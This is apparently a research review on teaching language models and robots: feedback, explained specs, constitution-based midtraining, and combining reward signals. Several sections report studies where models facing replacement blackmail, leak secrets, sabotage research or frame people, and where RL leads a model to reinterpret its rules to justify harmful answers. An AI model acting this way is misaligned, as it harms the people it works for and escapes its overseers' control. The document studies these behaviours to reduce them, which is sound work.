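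In *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026), however, models that received the same verdict on every mathematics problem did worse at first and then recovered. GPT-5 mini and o4-mini gained more from always being told they were wrong than from always being told they were right, perhaps because criticism made them check their work. But a verdict that never changes is easy to recognize as unreliable, and a usually correct teacher's occasional mistakes would be harder to detect. Voting among several answers also helped the models.

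Training on written feedback can make a model more compliant. Tayal and colleagues warn that models trained on comments may learn to follow them indiscriminately, and Klissarov and colleagues ask whether their own method could encourage flattery. Their concern is reasonable because the teacher in their method knows the solution and comments only after a wrong answer, so the student never sees a comment it should reject during training. A developer could counter this by having the teacher sometimes object to a right answer and rewarding the student for keeping it. Kleine Buening and colleagues add that their method can't distinguish a helpful user from one who is trying to steer the model towards harmful behaviour.

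## Giving reasons along with examples

A teacher can comment on what was wrong with a learner's answer, but she can also give reasons in advance, along with her examples. This helps because a set of examples usually fits more than one rule. Suppose a learner sees a shopper choose cream cheese over Brie, and several other cheap American cheeses over expensive European ones. The shopper may care about the price or the country, or she may like mild cheese. The learner needs to know which reason applies before he can choose something else for her, such as a coat.

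More examples of the same kind don't help, as Bayes' rule shows. If A and B are two possible rules and E is the set of examples,

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(E | A) / P(E | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

When both rules predict the examples equally well, the first fraction on the right is 1. A learner who thought beforehand that price was three times as likely as country to be the motive will still think so after seeing a thousand such examples. The teacher can change this by showing a case where the rules make different predictions, such as an expensive American cheese, or by telling the learner her reason. Developers of language models can't foresee every case in which two rules would make different predictions, so they can't rely on examples alone.

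People often work out the reasons for themselves. In 1989 the psychologist Michelene Chi and her colleagues had students think aloud while they studied worked examples in mechanics. The students who later solved more problems had more often explained to themselves why a step followed. In a later experiment, Chi's group prompted pupils to explain each sentence of a text about the circulation of the blood, and they learned more than pupils who read the text twice. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't require a model to explain anything, so developers have tried supplying the reasons as text.

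### Reading about the rules first

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) teach a model the reasons for its intended behavior after pretraining and before fine-tuning. They start with a model spec, which states how the model should behave and can also explain why, and use it to generate a large and varied set of documents that discuss it. The model trains on these documents as in pretraining, then on example conversations.

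Li and colleagues first tested the effect of reasons with two specs that contained the same cheese preferences. One spec justified them by affordability and the other by a liking for American culture. For each spec, they trained a separate copy of a small Llama model on documents about it, then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese. The affordability copy came to prefer cheaper items in unrelated areas such as art and transport, while the American-culture copy took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. In terms of Bayes' rule, the documents had changed how plausible each motive was before training on the conversations began.

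But documents about American values might make a model pro-American without affecting what it learns from cheese. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, separated the two effects by calculating

(both − examples only) − (documents only − neither)

where each term is how often a model expresses the value after that training. Suppose a model chooses the affordable item 40% of the time with neither, 45% with examples only, 55% with documents only and 70% with both. The documents add 15 points by themselves and 25 points when the examples follow, so the combination accounts for 10.

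Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment as closely as they could on six models. Of the twelve results, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. On Llama, the combination added 16 points for American values and nothing for affordability. On another model, Nemo, it added 20 points for affordability and nothing for American values. The documents can evidently steer what a model learns from ambiguous examples, but not reliably.

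### Fewer harmful acts

Li and colleagues' second experiment concerned more serious behaviour. A model works as a company's email agent and discovers from the messages that it may be replaced. It could prevent this by leaking secrets or putting an employee in danger. The new spec explained why a fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations in which the model had no tools to use and nothing to lose. The models took harmful actions at these rates:

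| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor examples | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

According to Baines and colleagues, the examples in the bottom row also contained written reasoning, so the documents are the only difference from the row above. When they retested the released models, they got nearly the same figures for examples alone. With documents, they measured 3% for Qwen2.5 and 11% for Qwen3. The documents therefore made a large difference to one model, but the other did almost as well without them.

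On both models, training on documents and then on examples without written reasoning also did better than training only on examples with reasoning. This could help developers who monitor a model by reading its reasoning and would rather not train that reasoning directly.

How much the documents help depends on how many examples follow them. Li and colleagues varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the documents at 41 million tokens (words or pieces of words). With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as many examples to do equally well, and Qwen3 needed a tenth as many if the examples included reasoning. But with the largest set of examples with reasoning, Qwen3 came close to zero harmful acts even without the documents. Either the documents had stopped helping or the test had become too easy to show any further benefit, and Li and colleagues say that harder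 tests are needed to find out.

### Examples that include their reasons

A developer can also put the reasons into the examples. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compared examples with and without reasons. They started with Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three tests that gave it the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

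Researchers first had Claude respond to thousands of similar scenarios and kept about 10,000 responses in which it behaved well. Training on these reduced the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. The researchers then generated new responses with an added instruction, such as to oppose deception and leave final decisions to people, and deleted the instruction before training. Claude behaved well in both sets, but in the second it reasoned more about its ethical obligations. In one response, it works out that changing some performance data would be falsification, and decides to object openly to the unfair way its bosses are using the data. Training on the best set produced this way reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

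The instruction may have changed the actions as well as the reasons, since a model that thinks harder about deception may also choose its actions more carefully. The first set still shows that a model can learn little from examples of good conduct alone, even when they closely resemble the test.

That resemblance is also a weakness, because a model can learn to pass the test without behaving better elsewhere. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like these, and it almost never resorted to blackmail. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues therefore looked for examples less like the test. The conversations mentioned at the start of this report, which give users advice about their dilemmas, worked best. Three million tokens of them did as well as about 85 million tokens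 of test-like scenarios, which had reduced misbehaviour to about 1%. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated assessment.

### How the advice was written

In one of these conversations, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences act faster. The rules require human approval for any measure that affects more than 10% of the network, because an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers. Attackers now exploit the delay this causes. The architect asks Claude what the new threshold should be. Claude declines to pick a number, explains why the operations teams and company leaders should take part in the decision, and suggests automating only measures that are easy to reverse.

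Claude wrote both sides of the conversations, in stages:

1. It broke down Anthropic's constitution into sections and invented situations that would test a principle from each.
2. It drafted the user's message, then rewrote it to sound more like a real person.
3. It answered with an added instruction to follow the constitution.
4. A fresh copy of Claude read the exchange next to the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit it better.

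Kutasov and colleagues left out some of these steps to see which mattered. Misbehaviour was 2% when they skipped rewriting the user's message, which is within the margin of error, but 19% when they skipped rewriting the answer, hardly better than before training. Most of the benefit therefore came from revising the answer with the principles in view, and advice about dilemmas is not enough by itself. The experiment doesn't show whether the revised answers worked because they gave better reasons or better advice.

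Google DeepMind researchers came to a similar view of revision. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes how they trained Gemini 3 Flash with both documents and advice conversations. They recommend that developers on a budget save their best model for criticising and rewriting the examples, although they didn't test this step separately.

They also found that examples that are sensible individually can teach the wrong behavior together. To teach the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, they wrote conversations in which it did so. The model learned to ask for clarification about everything, including "What is 1+1?". The team suspects that a document works better if it also explains when a trait should give way to something else.

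### The constitution as teaching material

Anthropic's constitution for Claude used to be a list of separate principles. The new version explains the reasons for them, and Anthropic says it has to be both a statement of ideals and "a useful artifact for training". Kutasov and colleagues used the constitution to generate documents such as blog posts, podcast transcripts and academic papers, along with stories about AI systems that behave well.

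The stories address the suspected cause of the misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, so when the model had tools and faced a threat to its existence, it may have relied on the science fiction about AI in its training data. There is some evidence for this, since it misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. A story can also give the reasons for an action by describing a character's thoughts, whereas an ordinary example would only show the action.

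Training on documents and stories together reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories targeted blackmail. The effect lasted through later RL that rewarded harmless behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues also tried turning the documents into questions and answers, but models learned the constitution's contents less well that way. They suspect that a model trained on such conversations partly learns that an assistant makes things up when people ask about its values.

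### Detailed rules or explained values

Anthropic's approach is one side of a dispute over what a spec should contain. *Claude's Constitution* compares the model to an experienced professional whom an employer trusts to use judgement instead of following a checklist. A model that knows why a rule exists should be able to act sensibly where the rule doesn't fit. In the same document, Anthropic accepts that judgement is less predictable and harder to evaluate. It also accepts that clear rules make sense where mistakes would be severe, so it keeps a few absolute prohibitions and explains those as well.

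OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, relies more on rules. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a mix of background values and explicit rules, with a process for changing them. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, defends rules in *Thoughts on Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which gives his personal view. He argues that people can debate a rule and decide on it, and then everyone follows it, including those who disagreed. He wants models to use common sense in new situations, but to interpret the rules rather than make up their own. Part of this argument is about who should decide how a model behaves, which no training experiment can settle.

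To test which kind of spec generalises better, Li and colleagues wrote three with the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second also explained the values behind each rule, and the third divided each rule into many more detailed ones. The second and third were equally long, and the models trained on the same amount of text about each spec. Both longer specs led to fewer harmful acts than the bare rules.

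One advantage of explanations was that models less often reinterpreted a rule to justify the harm it was supposed to prevent. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time with bare rules, 12% with more detailed rules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3 the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. These results support explaining the rules, but not leaving them vague, since every spec in the comparison had explicit rules at its core.

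### When later training rewards breaking the rules

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found no such advantage for explanations under harsher conditions. They trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions with the same rules, including one against helping anyone cause serious harm. The first gave no reasons. The second said the model must follow the rules because its constitution assigned them. The third derived the rules from American interests. For example, it said the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust.

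They then used RL to reward the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. After 60 steps, the models with a constitution gave harmful answers to 60% of these requests, compared with 82% for a model without one. After 120 steps there was little difference. The reason behind the rules had no consistent effect, and a model whose constitution left out the rule against harm resisted the training for about as long as the others.

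The models still remembered their rules. Before 92% of their harmful answers, they reasoned that the rules didn't apply, for example because a home-made knife was "just a small weapon". The model without a constitution reasoned this way before only 34% of its harmful answers.

This result contradicts Li and colleagues less directly than it seems to, because their later training agreed with the spec, whereas this training rewarded the model for breaking it. National advantage is also an odd reason to avoid harm, and a better one might have held up longer. Khursheed and colleagues trained only one model, once per constitution. But their result fits Kutasov and colleagues' caveat that they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

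### Knowing the principles and acting on them

A pupil can recite a rule without following it, and a model trained on millions of words about its principles may do the same. Kutasov and colleagues found that models that remembered more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less often, so training on the documents affected more than recall. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, a gap that remained in Claude Opus 4.5.

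In the Google DeepMind experiments, the first models trained on documents could list the intended traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. After weeks of failed attempts and some loss of the models' other abilities, the team got training on documents to improve results on most of its four safety tests, while training on the advice conversations improved results on all four.

Baines and colleagues measured the difference between knowing and acting. In their invented world, an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages and can either follow a charter that shares the work out fairly or pick the cheapest crew. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the fair crew was also the cheapest. When the fair crew was later not the cheapest, the model chose it 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning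 with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed so that the clerk chose a cheaper crew over the fair one. The resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time, although in conversation it endorsed the charter about as often as before.

Bayes' rule makes this less surprising. The other 98% of the examples fitted both motives, so only those 164 could distinguish them. Suppose a learner starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favor of the charter, and each distinguishing example is 99 times as probable if the motive is profit. The first example makes the odds even, and the second makes them 99 to 1 in favor of profit. Developers still have reason to worry, because real training data contain mistakes, and a few consistent ones could outweigh a great deal of explanation.

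Documents gave more protection in the email test. When 2% of Qwen2.5's examples went against the spec, the rate of harmful acts rose from 6% to 31% with documents, but to 65% without them. When 20% of the examples went against the spec, the rate with documents reached 67%, about the same as before any of this training.

A principle should also cover cases that no example shows. In the trading world, Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the examples. A model that had read about the charter followed those two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for one that hadn't. A second model improved only from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the documents described the two clauses without showing a clerk applying them. In an RL version of the experiment, a model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning and then chose the cheaper crew anyway.

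OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* had already reported a discouraging result with documents in March 2026. Researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well and another on documents about AI systems that behave badly. After further training in reasoning, neither differed overall from an ordinary model when acting as an agent. In conversation, both behaved at least as well as the ordinary model, perhaps because either set of documents drew attention to the subject. But the documents described fictional AI systems and didn't explain a spec for the model itself, and the researchers didn't follow them with examples of good conduct.

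Broad improvement may not require documents. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that RL on realistic scenarios improved behaviour across dozens of tests, including in areas the training hadn't covered.

Invented documents could also do harm. *Alignment pretraining could backfire* warns that a capable model may recognise them as fabricated and come to distrust the people who made them. One commenter replies that developers could tell the model that the stories are synthetic and what they are for. They also cite a 2025 study by Slocum and colleagues, in which the apparent reliability of a document's source made little difference to how well such training worked, but acknowledge that this may change with future models.

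## Which kinds of teaching to combine

Developers who use documents to explain a spec to a model usually add examples of the behaviour, and human teachers mix methods too. In *Human Natural Instruction of a Simulated Electronic Student*, Kaochar, Torres Peralta and colleagues (2011) studied which methods people choose when several are available. Their participants believed they were teaching a computer program, but a hidden person played the student.

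In one pilot study, six teachers typed whatever they liked while explaining how to build a wall of blocks. They constantly switched between naming objects ("this is a red block"), giving rules, dictating steps and offering praise. In another pilot, which used a small robot, teachers mostly dictated one step after another when the student couldn't answer. When the student could reply with a few stock phrases, teachers asked more questions and tested what it had understood.

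In the main study, 12 people taught a simulated aircraft to find cargo boats, measure their radiation and report on them. They could demonstrate a procedure, label boats on a map as examples, or send happy and frowning faces as feedback. Most used more than one method, though two only demonstrated. They demonstrated about equally often in all three phases of the session, but sent 62.5% of the faces in the last phase and only 7.5% in the first. Kaochar and colleagues conclude that praise and blame are most useful for refining behaviour learned in other ways. Early on, the student has also done little that a teacher could praise. The teachers in Sumers and colleagues' collecting game likewise began with descriptions and moved towards praise as the learner improved.

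### Every signal as a choice

A machine that accepts several kinds of teaching needs a way to add up what they tell it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every signal as a choice from a set of options. Each option c stands for some behaviour of the robot, ψ(c), and the probability that the teacher chooses it is

P(c | r) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

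where r is the reward function she has in mind, the sum runs over all her options c′, and β sets how reliably she picks the best one. With two options this is the Bradley-Terry formula. For other signals, most of the work lies in deciding what the options were:

| What the teacher does | What she could have chosen | What her choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares | Either of two movements | That movement |
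| Demonstrates | Any movement | That movement |
| Corrects | Any push on the robot's arm | The robot's movement, bent to fit the push |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or leaving it alone | The movement so far, then standing still |
| Instructs | Any instruction | All movements that obey it, equally likely |
| Punishes | Praise or punishment | The movement she had expected instead |

Suppose a robot can bring tea from the kitchen by going around a rug or over its corner, or it can stay where it is. Delivering the tea earns 10 points. Going around the rug loses 3 points for effort, while going over the corner loses 2 for effort and 4 for touching the rug. The robot also considers two other reward functions, one with no penalty for touching the rug and one with no points for delivering the tea.

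| Reward function | Around the rug | Over the corner | Stay in the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea and rug both matter | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Only the tea matters | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| Only the rug matters | −3 | −6 | 0 |

If the teacher demonstrates going around, the robot can rule out the last two rows, because each makes a different option best. If she compares going around with staying and prefers going around, the robot can rule out only the last row. If the robot sets off over the corner and she pushes it around the rug, it can rule out only the middle row. It can't learn the value of the tea from the push, since it would have delivered the tea either way. In this example, a comparison and a correction together rule out the same rows as one demonstration.

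That assumes she never makes a mistake. With β = 1, someone who cared only about the rug would still have a 5% chance of choosing to go around rather than stay. If the three rows started out equally likely, the comparison would lower the last row's probability from 33% to about 2%. To combine several signals, the robot multiplies their probabilities, as in Bayes' rule with independent evidence.

The teacher's choice of method can also be evidence. If she switches the robot off when she could have corrected it, perhaps no correction would have been good enough. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, a robot that took this into account learned more than one that didn't. But when the simulated person had picked a method without regard to the reward, treating the choice as evidence misled the robot, much as learners who assume they are being taught go wrong with people who aren't teaching.

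### What unlimited comparisons can settle

One demonstration told the robot more than one comparison, but Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove that the order reverses if the teacher can give unlimited feedback. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether the robot touches the rug. If Φ(x) lists the features of movement x, and w lists their weights, then preferring x to y means that

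w · (Φ(x) − Φ(y)) ≥ 0

Each such preference rules out some possible weights, and the volume of what remains measures the ambiguity.

Demonstrations, corrections and emergency stops all yield preferences of this kind, but only between certain movements. A demonstration ranks the best movement above others from the same starting point. A correction ranks an improved movement above the robot's own from the same starting point, and a stop ranks standing still above carrying on. A teacher who can compare any two movements can supply all these preferences, so unlimited comparisons never leave more ambiguity than any one of these methods. They leave less if at least one comparison adds information that method's preferences don't already imply.

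Comparisons between two poor options can show what a demonstration can't. Suppose the tea is worth only 5 points and the rug still matters. Going around scores 2, the corner scores −1 and staying scores 0. Going around is best whether the tea is worth 5 or 10, so demonstrating it can't show which value is right. But a teacher asked to choose between the corner and staying would pick the corner if the tea is worth 10 and staying if it is worth 5. The robot will need to know this if a sofa blocks the way around.

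The proof requires a teacher who ranks every pair of movements correctly, even when the two start in different places. With 1,000 possible movements, there are 499,500 pairs. Larian and colleagues also tested 1 to 20 randomly chosen pieces of feedback in a small grid. Demonstrations left the least ambiguity at every amount. Comparisons came close at 15 or more, while corrections and stops levelled off with much more ambiguity remaining.

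Some ambiguity remains however much feedback the teacher gives in one place. In a bungalow, for example, she can't show a robot how she feels about it using the stairs. Larian and colleagues prove a general version of this and propose an algorithm that chooses informative environments, then the feedback to give in them. They tested it on two sets of 50 simulated layouts, one of them with lava to avoid, and kept ten layouts in each set for the final test. They measured regret, the reward a robot loses by following what it learned instead of the true reward function.

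When lessons were well chosen, each kind of feedback alone brought regret to zero or close to it. Combining demonstrations with a second kind did too, but there was almost no regret left for the combination to remove. Random lessons with the same budget left more regret. On the lava layouts, random emergency stops worked better than random comparisons, because the stops tended to come just before the robot entered lava, whereas two random routes rarely differed in how much lava they touched. The choice of lessons therefore mattered more than the number of kinds of feedback, at least with a simulated teacher who knew the true reward and made no mistakes.

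### What a lesson costs

Real teachers also have limited time. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, people compared two clips in a few seconds, but demonstrations usually take much more work. Bıyık writes in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that adapting a general-purpose robot model to one task typically takes hundreds of expert demonstrations, usually given by remote control. Most users can't provide these. They can compare two movements, but the robot learns so little from each comparison that it may need far more comparisons than demonstrations.

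Suppose a demonstration takes two minutes to record and a comparison takes four seconds. The demonstration is worth the time only if it provides as much information as 30 comparisons. This is most plausible at the start, when the robot has almost no information about the reward. Later demonstrations often repeat what earlier ones showed, while a comparison can address whatever is still unclear.

Jeon and colleagues simulated a learner that could ask for a demonstration or a comparison in each of ten rounds and chose whichever it expected to rule out more reward functions. It asked for demonstrations first and comparisons later. With both, it had less regret than with demonstrations alone and needed fewer rounds than with comparisons alone. The simulation assumed that both requests took the same effort to answer. If demonstrations take more effort, as they usually do, the learner should switch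 to comparisons sooner.

Demonstrations that are quicker to record would have the opposite effect. Bıyık describes a system in which the user films her own hand doing the task, and the robot searches its existing recordings for similar movements. Filming the hand is about five times faster than recording a demonstration by remote control.

### Combining signals in training

Researchers had used demonstrations followed by comparisons well before this simulation. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues first trained a policy to imitate human players, then improved it with a reward model trained on both comparisons and demonstrations. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach the same performance. OpenAI later used the same order to train InstructGPT.

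Using more kinds of feedback at once has had mixed results. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments, including walking robots and motorway driving. Besides ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections, they used descriptions, which gave the average reward for a group of similar situations and actions, and comparisons between two descriptions. For each kind, they trained a reward model on about 10,000 pieces of feedback and used it for RL.

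The two kinds of feedback based on descriptions generally worked best, although demonstrations worked best on a simulated swimmer. Ordinary comparisons had no general advantage. But each description in this study was an exact number for one of thousands of narrow groups of situations, which few people could supply. The study also compared equal amounts of each kind of feedback, even though 10,000 demonstrations would take a person far longer than 10,000 comparisons.

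Metz and colleagues then averaged the predictions of all six reward models. On a running robot called HalfCheetah, the average did as well as the best single kind. On a two-legged walker, it did no better than a typical single kind, and sometimes worse. Giving more weight to models whose predictions seemed more certain did not reliably solve the problem, possibly because certainty was a poor predictor of accuracy.

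Some smaller combinations did better. In early trials on HalfCheetah, every pair of feedback types that left out corrections did better than either type alone. Corrections were the weakest type there, and adding them tended to make a combination worse. With averaging, a poor reward model affects the score of every action. If five models each score a good step 1 point above a bad one, and the sixth scores it 6 points below, the average favours the bad step. These trials covered only one environment, with four training runs for each combination, so they don't show that corrections generally make combinations worse.

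The study also weakens the case for choosing feedback only by how much ambiguity it removes. A reward model's closeness to the true reward poorly predicted how well the robot learned from it. On a simulated humanoid, some models that matched the true reward poorly still produced nearly expert behaviour.

### Different signals for different problems

Combining signals has a clearer purpose when one supplies information that the other can't. If someone pushes a robot's arm away from a laptop, she may also change the arm's height and its distance from the wall, so the robot can't tell which change she wanted. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), she can instead move the laptop while the robot's movement stays the same, so only the laptop's position can explain the correction. The method learns from both kinds of correction and can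 learn preferences that pushing the robot could not reveal, such as which objects should be near each other.

Language can also tell a robot what to pay attention to. The method in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses typed corrections to change how a robot represents its surroundings. Participants might, for example, correct a robot that carried coffee over electronics. The researchers combined these corrections with demonstrations that experts had recorded on a real robot arm, so users can say what matters without steering the arm.

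Bıyık describes a system called ReWiND that divides the work differently. A model learns to estimate progress from video and a written instruction, using a few demonstrations of various tasks and recordings from other robots as training data. A user can then teach a new task by describing it in a sentence, and the robot practices with the model's progress estimates as its reward. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice made the starting policy about five times better.

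Once a robot is in use, its owner can take over when something goes wrong. Bıyık's lab treats this as more than an extra demonstration, because the moment she steps in is also informative. For a single pair of actions, its model gives the probability of an intervention as

P(intervention) = F(Q_own − Q_robot − c)

Q_own is the value of what she would do, Q_robot is the value of what she expects the robot to do, and c is the effort of stepping in. F is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose her own action has a value of 5 and the effort of stepping in is 2. If she expects the robot's action to have a value of 4, she steps in 16% of the time. If she expects it to have a value of 1, she steps in 98% of the time.

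When she doesn't step in, the robot can infer that its action was probably acceptable, though not necessarily the best. TAMER avoids this inference from silence, which is sound only if she is watching and able to intervene. If she were out of the kitchen, a robot that made this inference would conclude that she approved of everything it did there, even though she had seen none of it.
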